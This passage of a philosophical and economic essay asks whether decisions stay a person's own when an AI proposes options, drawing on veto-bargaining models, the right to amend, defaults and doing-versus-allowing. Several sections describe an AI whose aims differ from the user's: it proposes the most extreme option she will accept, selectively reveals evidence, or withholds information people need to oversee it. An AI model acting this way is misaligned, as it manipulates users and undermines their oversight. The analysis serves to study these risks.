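Those two examples favour the view that nothing is lost when an AI thinks of the options. Its defenders can point out that most people have always got many of their options from others. If Mara asked a solicitor about her brother's offer, they might well suggest selling half of her share and keeping a room. The decision would still be Mara's, just as Jones's was still hers after a friend mentioned what she had overlooked. An AI can make the same kind of suggestion at midnight and for very little money, which matters a great deal to someone who can't easily phone for advice.

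The research on act generation strengthens their case. People miss good options when they think on their own, and paying them doesn't help. Under the dental restrictions, a third of the dishes people thought of were poor choices, because they came from old habits. An AI that took the restrictions into account could have suggested better ones. If the AI had included the fourth reply among Mara's options, her decision would have expressed more of what she cares about than one she reached alone without thinking of that reply.

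People can also recognize objectives as their own even if they did not think of them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them and then showed them a longer list. The participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they then picked as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The missing objectives were apparently theirs all along, though they needed somebody else's list to identify them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only self-generated thoughts belong to a person.

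Finally, the philosophers who put the most weight on deliberation do not clearly deny that a decision can be one's own when someone else thought of the option. In Korsgaard's model, reason decides whether to act on proposals, and Harriet, her example from Austen's Emma, goes wrong by accepting verdicts. Emma takes advice too. After she mocks the harmless Miss Bates at a picnic, her friend Mr Knightley tells her that it was badly done, and she visits Miss Bates the next morning to make amends. The visit is entirely Emma's own, even though his reproach changed what she did.

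This case is largely convincing for a single decision, but weaker as a defence of finished drafts. Mr Knightley gave Emma a reason to feel ashamed and left her to think of the visit herself, and a good solicitor asks what a client wants before suggesting anything. An AI that starts with a complete draft skips both steps. Human advisers also differ from one another, but Guingrich and colleagues point out that millions of people consult a handful of models. A few clients lose out if their solicitor never thinks of splitting a share, but if a popular model never suggests it, the idea may disappear from thousands of families' negotiations at once.

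### Handing over weighty decisions

Some decisions may be too serious to hand over even to an adviser who is always right. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and citizens harm themselves, as well as the people they decide about, when they outsource such decisions to AI. She assumes for the sake of argument that the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Even then, she argues, a judge who merely reports the AI's sentence fails to act as a moral agent, because the judge has not endorsed it as her own judgement about this particular defendant.

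Susienka's account of the harm to the judge herself draws on the American philosopher John Dewey. He thought people develop fully only if they help form the values they live by, and that they lose their sense of "effective responsibility" when their contribution seems not to matter. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself also has to ask whether the law that demands it is a good one. If she stops passing such sentences herself, she loses practice at asking that question. Susienka doubts that letting judges override the AI would solve the problem, since people under pressure to be efficient would seldom do it.

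Susienka predicts that outsourcing will wear down people's capacities, but she gives no measurements of judges or doctors. She expects the damage to come mainly from repetition, although she thinks that a single outsourced decision is already a problem. Her argument does not depend on who thought of the options. A judge could ask an AI which sentences the law allows, study the defendant's circumstances and choose a sentence with a full sense of what it will do to him. The judge would then bear the weight that Susienka wants her to bear. She would also have to be able to add a sentence to the list if she concluded that the right one was missing.

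## How much does it matter whether a person can amend the proposal?

A judge who can add a missing sentence to an AI's list has more power than one who can only turn the list down. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of difference since the 1970s, mostly for cases where one side writes a proposal and another votes on it. Their models measure how far the result is from what the approver wanted. This gives a good idea of what she loses when she can't change the proposal, though whether the decision is hers is a separate question.

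### Take it or leave it

In many American states, local voters have to approve the school budget. The usual theory was that majority voting would produce the median voter's preferred budget. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that somebody first has to put that budget to a vote. If one group, which they call the *agenda setter*, controls what goes on the ballot, voters can only choose between its proposal and the budget that applies if they vote no. They had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs a bigger budget.

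Suppose Mara has sold her half of the house and is deciding what share of the €200,000 to hold in stocks. She wants 50 per cent, and dislikes going over that as much as falling short by the same amount. If she approves nothing, the money stays in a fund with 20 per cent in stocks. A bank's AI makes one proposal, which she can only accept or reject, and the AI's objective favours 90 per cent.

The fallback of 20 is 30 points below the share Mara wants, so she will accept any share within 30 points of that, from 20 to 80. An AI that knows this proposes 80, the acceptable share closest to its objective. (She is indifferent between 80 and the fallback, and the model assumes that people say yes in a tie. Proposing 79 would break the tie.) Mara approves, and she is no better off than if she had never consulted the AI.

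The worse her fallback, the further a proposal can be from what she prefers and still get her approval. If the fallback were 5 per cent, she would accept anything from 5 to 95, so the AI would get its full 90. If it were 35, she would accept nothing above 65, so the AI could get only 65.

Romer and Rosenthal proved a similar result for a whole electorate. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and may increase it. So voters can be better off if a school board may raise some tax without asking them, because that improves their fallback. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted "zero-base" budgeting, under which a programme's funding lapses unless legislators renew it. If legislators won't consider closing a programme, the agency that runs it can ask for a great deal of money.

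Mara's control over the outcome therefore depends partly on the fallback, which isn't in the proposal, and choosing it herself would help her a lot. With a fallback of 50, she would accept only a share of 50. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, someone who can set the fallback in advance can achieve as much with a veto as with any other way of controlling a better-informed agent.

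### What the proposer knows

The AI could propose exactly 80 because it knew what Mara would accept. If she had wanted 40 and the AI had wrongly guessed 50, she would have rejected 80 and kept the fallback, which is the worst result for the AI. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies proposers who face this uncertainty and can offer a menu of options. Under plausible conditions, the proposer does best by offering every option between the fallback and its own ideal, and the person with the veto then often gets exactly what she wants.

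Developers personalize AI assistants so that their drafts will suit the user better. But if an assistant's objective differs from Mara's, the same information about her lets it predict how much she will tolerate, so her veto protects her less the more information the assistant has.

The AI may also control what she knows. According to *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), a proposer gains further power by revealing only part of the relevant information, provided the two sides' aims are likely to differ enough. An AI that writes both the proposal and the summary of the evidence for it could do this.

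### An AI that sets the agenda

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how language models behave as agenda setters. In each game, copies of one model represented three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its group. One representative publicly requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback.

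In one game, these were the payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Never offered | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting group's representative vetoed the offer because the group would have lost 9 points, and everyone got the fallback. In 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer got a deal that benefited everyone in only 6. A proposer choosing plans at random would have offered such a deal about half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number of deals rose to 31. Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that would have lost vetoed all 83 of the others.

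The vetoes therefore gave complete protection, but they could not produce a good deal. The proposer was also much less shrewd than Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who would have offered the plan in the last row and got 57 points instead of 41. So when people can't amend an AI's proposals, the AI may exploit them, or it may make a clumsy proposal that leaves both sides with a fallback neither wanted. Ali didn't test a right to amend, but in all 60 games the plan the threatened group requested would have left everyone better off.

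### Changing the number

If Mara can change the AI's proposal without any effort, she ends up with 50 per cent in stocks whatever the AI proposes and whatever the fallback is. In practice, amending takes some effort. Suppose she minds that effort as much as being 5 points away from what she wants. She then won't correct a proposal that is off by 5 points or less, so the AI proposes 55 and she accepts.

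In this example, the right to amend reduces her loss from 30 points to 5, even though she never uses it. When she has the right, her unedited approval shows that the result is within 5 points of what she wants, rather than only within 30. An observer who counted her edits might conclude that the right made no difference, because she makes none either way.

Even an AI that is trying to give users what they want can unintentionally exploit their reluctance to correct it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who know how to do a task but differ in how they would like it done. Explaining their preferences to the AI takes effort. People whose preferences are close to the average accept the AI's default output, people further away explain what they want, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves. The output is furthest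 from the preferences of people who accept the default but differ from the average by almost enough to make explaining worth the effort.

Castro and colleagues give the example of a journalist who uses an AI with a slight political lean. She can steer the article back towards her own views if she has time, but more of the lean gets into print when the news is breaking. In their model, when everyone uses the AI, more of its bias passes into what people publish as steering takes more effort, and the bias disappears as that effort approaches zero.

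It also matters whether a person can edit a draft directly or has to ask the AI to revise it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested whether changing the context of a business decision could make language models reverse their recommendations. The version of Meta's Llama with alignment training, in which developers train a model towards values they have chosen, was much less able to change its recommendation than the version without it. Park concludes that better prompts can't always overcome what a vendor has built in. If Mara can only ask for 50 per cent, the AI may return a thoughtful case for 75, but if she can type "50" into the form herself, she doesn't need the AI to agree.

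### Pressing "try again"

Many drafting tools have a button like the refresh button on Mark's menu. If drafts vary at random, the user has to decide when to stop looking, just as someone viewing flats does.

Suppose each draft has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each look costs *c*. She can always go back to the best draft so far, which has quality *τ*. The next draft beats it with probability 1 − *τ*, and when it does, it is better by (1 − *τ*)/2 on average. So the expected gain from another look is (1 − *τ*)²/2. She should continue while this is more than *c* and accept once she has a draft of quality

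*τ* = 1 − √(2*c*).

If *c* is 0.02, she should accept the first draft whose quality is at least 0.8. On average, she will see five drafts, lose 0.1 to looking at them, and accept one with a quality of 0.9, which leaves a net result of 0.8. Taking the very first draft, whatever its quality, would give her 0.48 on average, so the button improves her result considerably.

The general rule, which also works for other distributions, comes from the economist Martin Weitzman. One should stop once an option is good enough that the expected improvement from another look no longer justifies the effort. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the rule to software that generates several answers and keeps the best. Its method needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers to match the quality achieved by generating a fixed number. A second model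 scores the answers. If a drafting tool works this way, it discards most of the drafts by someone else's standard before the user sees one.

The rule assumes that each draft is an independent draw from the same distribution, so it fails if the AI chooses its drafts strategically. Suppose the bank's AI knows Mara's limits and proposes 80 every time she presses the button. Another look then takes effort and gains her nothing, so she should accept the first proposal, however small that effort is. Kalayci and colleagues note that no stopping rule can guarantee good results if an adversary may choose the distribution.

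A person who can reject a proposal has better prospects if the AI is unsure what she wants, because her rejection may lead it to make a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) finds that the chance to reject and wait for a better proposal can take away most of a proposer's power when both sides are patient. But under some conditions the proposer can keep its power by "leapfrogging", which means first winning over people who have little to gain from a change and then asking more of those who held out.

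Current chatbots fall between the two cases. They produce drafts partly at random, but training determines which drafts are likely. Suppose the bank's AI proposes shares spread evenly between 70 and 90, and Mara minds each look as much as 0.4 points of error. By the same rule, she should accept any share of 74 or lower. Even if she searches perfectly, she will end up on average more than 20 points above the 50 she wants, which one edit would have given her.

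### When the AI knows more

So far Mara has known that she wants 50 per cent. But people often consult an AI because they don't know what they should want, in which case a right to amend is less useful. If Mara didn't know, she could change 80 to 50, but she couldn't tell whether that was an improvement.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses this situation for a boss and a subordinate. The boss has *formal authority*, the right to decide. She chooses among projects that look identical until somebody investigates them, and some are so bad that she would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. The subordinate investigates and recommends the project he likes best. If the boss has also investigated successfully, she overrules him whenever she prefers another project. If not, she does best to approve his recommendation, which gives him *real authority*,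 meaning effective control over the decision.

Suppose the boss has a 20 per cent chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has a 90 per cent chance. The subordinate then effectively decides 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9), even though the boss can always overrule him. She may be glad of this. If his favourite project is worth 70 per cent as much to her as her own favourite, his help raises her expected result from 20 to about 70 per cent of the best possible, leaving aside the effort of investigating.

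A boss with too much to do loses real authority because she has less time to investigate each decision. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they had no involvement before it arrived. Park applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that in research, whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

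Aghion and Tirole also find that close supervision discourages a subordinate from investigating, since the boss may overrule him. It isn't clear that this applies to software, but another of their results seems more relevant. If the two sides' aims differ enough, the subordinate is better off withholding information that would help the boss check his work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) raises the possibility that a strategic AI would have a similar incentive to withhold information people need to use their authority over it.

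A less-informed person may do better without a veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition for a simple case, which we can apply to Mara's savings. Suppose the right share of stocks for her depends on facts that only the AI knows, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The AI always prefers a share that is *b* points too high, and the fallback is *f* percent. Mara does better by letting the AI decide if *b* is at most (100 − *f*)/3. With a fallback of 40 percent, the limit is 20 points, so she should give up her veto if *b* is 10. If *b* is 30, she should keep it, provided that she isn't too averse to risk.

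A veto can hurt the person who holds it because the AI has to shape its proposals to get them past her. She then learns less from them and is sometimes left with a poor fallback. But this result depends on how the situation is modeled. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is better than delegation whenever it deters the agent from making bad proposals and such proposals would otherwise be common enough.

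These results are about how well Mara does, and she can do well without the decision being her own. If she gives up her veto because the AI's bias is small, for example, the AI may choose a better portfolio than she could have.

### A proposer with the right aim

If the AI's objective favours 50 per cent, just as Mara does, it proposes 50 and she loses nothing by being unable to amend. It might seem that amendment matters only when an AI has the wrong aim. But suppose that one side's aim then changes, with a fallback of 20 throughout:

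| Aims | Result if Mara can only accept or reject | Result if she can amend freely |
|---|---|---|
| Mara wants 50, the AI aims at 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mara wants 50, the AI aims at 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Mara wants 40, the AI aims at 50 | 50 | 40 |

The result follows her aim if she can amend the proposal freely, but if she can only accept or reject it, the result follows the AI's aim as long as it stays within her limits. This difference is not visible in the first row because the two aims happen to agree there.

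A better-designed AI would aim at whatever Mara wants, so its proposal would fall to 40 when she changed her mind. Her values would then affect the result, but only through the AI's objective, which an update could change without her knowledge. If the AI began to aim at 70, she would approve 70.

On the endorsement theories, the 50 per cent can still be Mara's own choice if she approves it because she judges it right for her. But she would have approved any share from 20 to 80 per cent, so her approval guarantees at most that she considered the proposal at least as good as the fallback. Taking the money out of the old fund might then be her own decision, while the exact share is the AI's.

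The models can't show whether she judged 50 to be right, because they don't distinguish a careful yes from a careless one. They also assume that she knew what she wanted before she saw the proposal and that the effort of amending is only a drawback. Mill would count that effort as exercise for her faculties.

### What each right lets a person determine

A person can also have the right to make a *counterproposal*, which replaces the draft with a different kind of option. The four rights give Mara control over different things. The last column assumes that the AI aims at 90 and the fallback is 20.

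| Right | What Mara determines | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Whether the proposal replaces the fallback | 80 |
| Choose from a menu | Which of the listed options takes effect | 80 if the menu is 80, 85 and 90; 50 if it covers everything from 20 to 90 |
| Amend | The terms of the proposal | 50, or 55 if amending costs 5 points |
| Counterpropose | What kind of option is under consideration | Up to her; she might spend the money on her care instead |

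A short menu can be worth no more than a single proposal, as the second row shows, but a full menu is worth as much as free amendment. Amending gives her control over the terms, but she is still answering the AI's question of how much to put in stocks. To ask whether she should invest the money at all, she needs to make a counterproposal. The line between the right to amend and the right to counterpropose isn't sharp. Adding the piano to a letter that accepts her brother's offer is an amendment, but offering him half of her share and keeping a room would replace most of the letter.

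A counterproposal also has to be able to affect the outcome. The representatives in Ali's games could request any plan, but the proposer was free to ignore them. Without the extra information about who would gain, the proposer put the requested plan to a vote in only 4 of 60 games. Mara is in a similar position if she can make suggestions only by prompting the AI. If she can write her own letter and have the software send it as written, she no longer depends on how the AI responds.

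The same rights can also give different people different amounts of control. Suppose the bank gives Mara and a fast typist the same form with an editable box, and both want the number in it to be 50 per cent. Mara has to select each character through her implant, so correcting the number is as bad for her as leaving it wrong by 25 points. For the typist, correcting it is only as bad as leaving it wrong by 5. The AI can therefore get the typist to approve 55 per cent and Mara to approve 75.

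## Is failing to stop an AI's proposal the same as choosing it?

When Mara was deciding how to invest her savings, nothing changed until she approved something. In Version E of her reply, the letter goes out after an hour unless she stops it. Suppose she reads the same draft in Versions A and E and is happy with it. In Version A she clicks, and in Version E she goes back to her book. Her brother gets the same letter at three o'clock either way, and he can't tell whether it followed from something she did or something she didn't do.

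Philosophers have mostly examined this difference in cases of harm, because many people believe doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. So suppose Mara's brother has told her in confidence that he lost his job. The AI's draft says how sorry she is about the job and copies in their cousins. Mara notices this, but in Version A she clicks anyway, and in Version E she lets the hour run out.

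### Starting a sequence or letting it run

The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, compares two rescues. In one, people hurrying to save five others from the tide leave behind a man who is in danger from something else. In the other, the man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Either way, one person dies and five live. Foot thinks the rescuers may leave the man behind but may not drive over him, because driving over him would start the sequence of events that kills him, while leaving him behind only allows a sequence they didn't start to continue.

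Foot explains the difference through rights. People have a right to freedom from interference, and sometimes also a right to other people's help. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help.

But she did not think the important distinction was between acts and omissions. Switching off a respirator is an act, yet she considered it morally the same as allowing the patient to die. She added that the moral problems would be the same if respirators had to be switched on every morning, so that doctors could end treatment by doing nothing.

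An approval button and a countdown differ in this way, since Mara has to press the button to send the letter but has to stop the countdown to keep it from being sent. If Foot is right about respirators, this difference alone can't determine whether Mara harms her brother or only allows him to come to harm. It also matters who started the sequence. If a care company installed the countdown, Mara lets something continue that began without her, but she is less like a bystander if she switched it on herself.

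The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a similar case, in which someone poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Nathan Hanna argues that the poisoner must give the warning even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Staying silent about one's own poison is therefore worse than allowing a harm one didn't set in motion, though Hanna doesn't think it is equivalent to killing someone now. Similarly, Mara has a stronger duty to check the letters if she started the countdown, whether or not her advance permission made them her decisions.

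### Why she lets it run

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. In his view, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it if their most direct contribution is a failure to act.

Quinn makes an exception for some machines. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the tracks ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the people in the water. He thinks you kill the person on the tracks even though you do nothing, because the train acts as your agent. If you had let it run for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would only have let the person die.

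On Quinn's view, how we classify Mara's silence in Version E depends on her reason for it. If she lets the countdown run because she wants her cousins to know about the job, the software acts for her, and she exposes her brother just as she would by clicking. If she lets it run because using the implant tires her, and she would have been glad if a carer had stopped it, she only allows the letter to go out.

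### Counting the alternatives

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to make the distinction between making something happen and allowing it precise, and concluded that it doesn't matter much. In *Negation and Abstention*, he imagines a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. If someone pushes it over, very few of the ways they could have moved would have had that result. If the vehicle is already rolling and they could have stopped it by putting a rock in its path, nearly all the ways they could have moved would have let it fall. Bennett's distinction is roughly this difference in how many of the person's possible movements lead to the fall.

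The same count distinguishes Mara's two versions. Suppose she could select any of 200 things on her screen, one of which is the button. In Version A, the letter goes out only if she selects the button. In Version E, it goes out if she selects any of the other 199 or does nothing. So she makes the letter go out in Version A and allows it to go out in Version E.

Bennett thinks the distinction, defined this way, obviously has no basic moral significance, because it can't matter how many other movements would have had the same result. He admits this would be less obvious if we measured the alternatives differently. He does think it is worse to contribute to a harm that one could easily have avoided. Mara can avoid exposing her brother with no effort in Version A and with one click in Version E. If the click is easy for her, Bennett would see almost no difference between the versions, but if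 clicking takes her several minutes, she has a partial excuse in Version E.

Bennett also denies that keeping still is always an omission. In his example, Henry sits in a room full of metallic dust, which will settle and close an electric circuit if he doesn't move for two minutes. Bennett holds that Henry makes the circuit close by sitting still. Many philosophers disagree with him about Henry, but some real devices work similarly. People who type with their eyes often select a letter by keeping their gaze still on its key.

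### Is a click a push or a release?

One could also argue that Mara only allows the harm when she clicks, because the AI wrote the letter and the approval step was just stopping it from going out. Foot compared one kind of allowing to *enabling*. According to *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), she meant removing an obstacle that is "holding back a train of events".

Some philosophers, including Quinn and Bennett, count removing an obstacle as doing, while others treat it as allowing or as a category of its own. Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Nobody would say that a gunman merely allows the bullet to leave the gun, so we can't excuse Mara just because her click released a letter that was ready to send.

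Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, argues that whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing harm depends on who owns the barrier. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob, who needs to get to hospital, drives the car away. Bob harms Victor if the car is Victor's, but merely refuses to help him if the car is Bob's. Woollard's reason is that nothing genuinely belongs to a person, not even their own body, unless their wishes about it count for more than other people's. People therefore need protection from both the actions and the needs of others.

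On this view, it matters that the news about the job belongs to Mara's brother, who told her in confidence. The approval step protected something of his, so she seems to do him harm by clicking. It would be different if the AI had drafted a transfer of €1,000 from her savings as a gift to him and she had stopped it. Woollard discusses someone who learns that their accountant is about to give away a tenth of their income to save lives in a poor village, and tells him not to. She holds that this person only allows harm, because the money is theirs. So vetoing a proposal can count as merely allowing harm, even though it is an act.

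A simpler reason to say that Mara does harm when she clicks is that nothing is under way in Version A until she does. The draft could stay on her screen for years. Samuel Rickless usually treats removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he makes an exception for someone who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man on a gallows. Nothing threatens the man until the trapdoor opens, so opening it starts the sequence that kills him. Similarly, nothing threatens to expose Mara's brother until she approves the letter.

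These arguments are about how much justification Mara needs, and they don't settle whether she decided. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a man, Jones, who plans to drown his young cousin, finds the boy unconscious in the bath and leaves him there. Jones clearly decided to let his cousin die, whether or not that is as bad as drowning him.

### Letting the hour pass

Jones shows that an omission can be a decision, but many are not. Suppose the AI's letter is harmless again and accepts the offer for the house. If Mara reads it, concludes that her brother should have the house and lets the countdown run out, she has decided to sell. Her omission is intentional, and it expresses her view of the sale as well as a click would.

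Suppose instead that she sees the notice, means to read the letter after lunch and forgets. She may be accountable for the result, because she knew about the deadline and could have checked. But she never made up her mind about the house, so the sale doesn't express her values. Her negligence may reveal something else about her, such as how little attention she pays to her messages.

If her implant was disconnected that afternoon and the notice never reached her, she neither decided to sell nor neglected anything. We might still say she "didn't stop" the letter, but only in the sense that her neighbour Tom didn't stop it either.

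Two other cases are harder to classify. Mara might see the notice, dread the subject and choose to let the software deal with it. She has then made a decision, but only to leave the question to the AI. Or she might read the letter carefully and still be weighing it when the hour ends. She has thought about the sale more than many people who click, yet she hasn't decided to sell. In Version A, the letter would have waited until she had finished.

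Mara's silence looks the same in all five cases, so a designer who wants to know whether she decided would need other evidence, such as whether she opened the draft. Even then, the designer could not tell whether she had agreed or run out of time.

### When silence counts as consent

In ordinary life people do sometimes agree by saying nothing. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* explains the American philosopher's example of a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of on Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, so the board members have consented. Simmons sets five conditions for this kind of consent, which we can apply to Version E:

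| Simmons's condition | What Version E would need |
|---|---|
| It is clear that consent is called for, and the person knows this. | Mara has seen the notice and understands that silence will send the letter. |
| There is a definite and reasonable time for objecting, and the person knows how to object. | She has long enough to think about selling half a house, and she knows which button stops the letter. |
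| The person knows when that time ends. | The notice gives the deadline, and the software keeps to it. |
| Objecting is reasonably easy. | She can stop the letter with a click or two. |
| Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person. | Stopping the letter doesn't, for example, switch off the software she needs to speak. |

Simmons illustrates the last two conditions with a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm. The problems in Version E are less extreme. An hour may be long enough to decide about a dinner invitation, but hardly long enough to decide about a house. And if Mara needs a carer to connect her implant, she may be able to object easily in the afternoon but not at all at night.

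The notice must also give Mara enough information. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent is valid only if people understand that they are giving it, how to refuse and what they are consenting to. A message that says only "Your reply to your brother will be sent at 3 p.m." might tell her how to refuse, but not that she is about to sell.

Some philosophers require less for consent than Simmons does. *Consent ain't anything* (2016) argues that neither an attitude nor an action is necessary, and that the absence of dissent is enough as long as people are in a suitable position to know what is going on and have access to dissent. By contrast, according to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz holds that an omission can be consent only if the person believes it will change what somebody else is entitled or obliged to do. If Mara forgets about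 the letter over lunch, she has no such belief while the hour runs out, so she doesn't consent on Raz's definition, even though she could have objected.

Silence can meet all five of Simmons's conditions without expressing approval. He separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude, because a board member may stay silent only to avoid being the only objector. That member has still consented, and the others can plan on meeting on Tuesday. Similarly, Mara's silence could entitle her brother to rely on the letter even if she has serious doubts about selling. Her silence would make her the principal, in Goffman's sense, without making the decision an expression of her values.

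### What an unchanged default reveals

The best-known evidence on how much silence reveals comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Some were asked to imagine they had just moved to a state where people are not donors unless they sign up. Others imagined a state where people are donors unless they opt out. The rest had to choose without a default. People who were given a default could change it with just a click.

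| Default | Agreed to be donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% |
| Donor | 82% |
| No default | 79% |

If the three groups were otherwise alike, about 21 per cent of each would have refused to be donors when asked directly. But 58 per cent of the people who had to sign up remained non-donors. So at least 37 of those 58 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, represent people who would have agreed if asked directly. *In the Literature* (2005) notes that the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

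Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In Austria, where people count as donors unless they object, the consent rate was 99.98 per cent. In neighbouring Germany, where people have to sign up, it was 12 per cent. Austrians and Germans are unlikely to differ that much in what they want, so we can't conclude that nearly every Austrian had decided to be a donor.

The effect on actual donations was far smaller. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16 per cent. Families may object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), stresses that presumed consent is only one of many factors that affect donation rates, and recommends investing in the infrastructure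 for obtaining and transplanting organs.

In the online experiment, the opt-out default gave almost the same result as asking people directly. A defender of countdowns could argue that a well-chosen default gives most people what they would have chosen anyway. That may be a good reason to use one, but it doesn't mean that each person chose, and some may not have had a preference beforehand. Johnson and Goldstein (2004) argue in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* that people construct such decisions in response to the question, so how it is asked influences the answer.

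The same caution applies to AI proposals. If a company finds that users let 95 per cent of its countdown letters go out, it can't conclude that they would have approved 95 per cent of them. It would learn more by showing some users the same letters with two buttons, "send" and "don't send". It would also have to count the people who pressed neither, because doing nothing about a real letter always has a result, such as Mara's brother having to wait.

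### Blaming the nurse

Experiments on medical AI suggest that lay people care less than many philosophers do about the difference between approving a proposal and failing to stop it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with a total of 780 participants, who read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died a preventable death. Participants then rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff and the hospital's board.

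In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions. In one, the nurse had to authorize the system's decisions, as in Mara's Version A. In another, she could only intervene when necessary, which is closer to Version E. In the third, the system ran without human oversight. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorize decisions or could only intervene. They held her much less responsible when there was no oversight, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large difference. Their ratings of the AI system were about the same in all three versions.

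The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system was under *meaningful human control*. This required the system to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and limits. When the system failed these requirements, participants shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but their ratings of the nurse did not change noticeably. This result does not settle whether people blame her more than her actual control justifies.

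Foot could accept these results and still distinguish doing from allowing, though they seem to count against that distinction. She thought that leaving a child to drown in a bath can be as bad as pushing the child under, partly because we owe children a special duty of care. Nurses have a duty of care to their patients too, so a nurse who fails to stop a mistake may deserve as much blame as one who authorizes it. The philosophers' clearest contrasts involve strangers, to whom people owe less. Repeating the experiment with a visitor standing next to the stop button, instead of a nurse, would help show whether the duty of care explains the results.

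Participants may also have seen the nurse as doing the same thing in both versions, namely failing to catch the machine's error. Some earlier research suggests otherwise. A 2014 study by Christian Barry and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people treat removing a barrier to harm as different from both doing and allowing harm. If participants had seen the nurse's authorization as removing a barrier, we might have expected them to judge it differently from a failure to intervene. But experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that moral judgements influence whether people classify something as doing or allowing. So participants who already blamed the nurse may have come to see her failure to intervene as something she did.

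The ratings also concern responsibility for a death, which is closer to accountability than to attributability. A nurse who examined the patient and then authorized the low priority made a judgement about that patient, even if a bad one. A nurse who was busy in another room when the system assigned the priority may deserve just as much blame for not watching the screen, but she made no judgement about the patient.

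## Can one general permission cover many later AI actions?

In Version D of Mara's reply, the AI accepts her brother's offer under a rule she set months earlier. Like the nurse in the other room, she makes no judgement about the case at hand, but she did once judge that any price above €180,000 was good enough. If a judgement about a whole class of cases carries over to each case, people could own thousands of AI actions they never see.

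### Deciding on a kind of action

Judgements often carry over to later actions in this way. A tenant who sets up a standing order is still the one paying her rent on the first of the month, even if she is asleep. Bratman's theory helps explain why. He treats a policy as an intention with general content, such as the intention to fasten one's seat belt whenever one drives. When a driver with this policy notices that she is about to drive, she forms the intention to buckle up now without weighing whether to do so. Bratman thinks people need plans and policies because they have little time to deliberate when they act. The same idea helps explain Mele's example of Al, who unlocks his office every morning without deciding to. He is carrying out what he settled long ago.

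Bratman adds that people can block a policy in a particular case without giving it up. A driver who normally wears a seat belt might leave it off while crossing a frozen lake so that she can get out if the ice breaks. She can do this because she applies the policy herself and sees the ice. Mara isn't there when the AI applies her rule. She decided on a type of action, accepting offers above a certain price. The AI classes her brother's message as such an offer, and nobody asks whether she would have set the rule aside in this case.

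That matters more when the cases can differ in ways Mara cares about. One rent payment is much like another. But if she told the AI to answer her brother however it thought best, she would have decided little except who would answer him.

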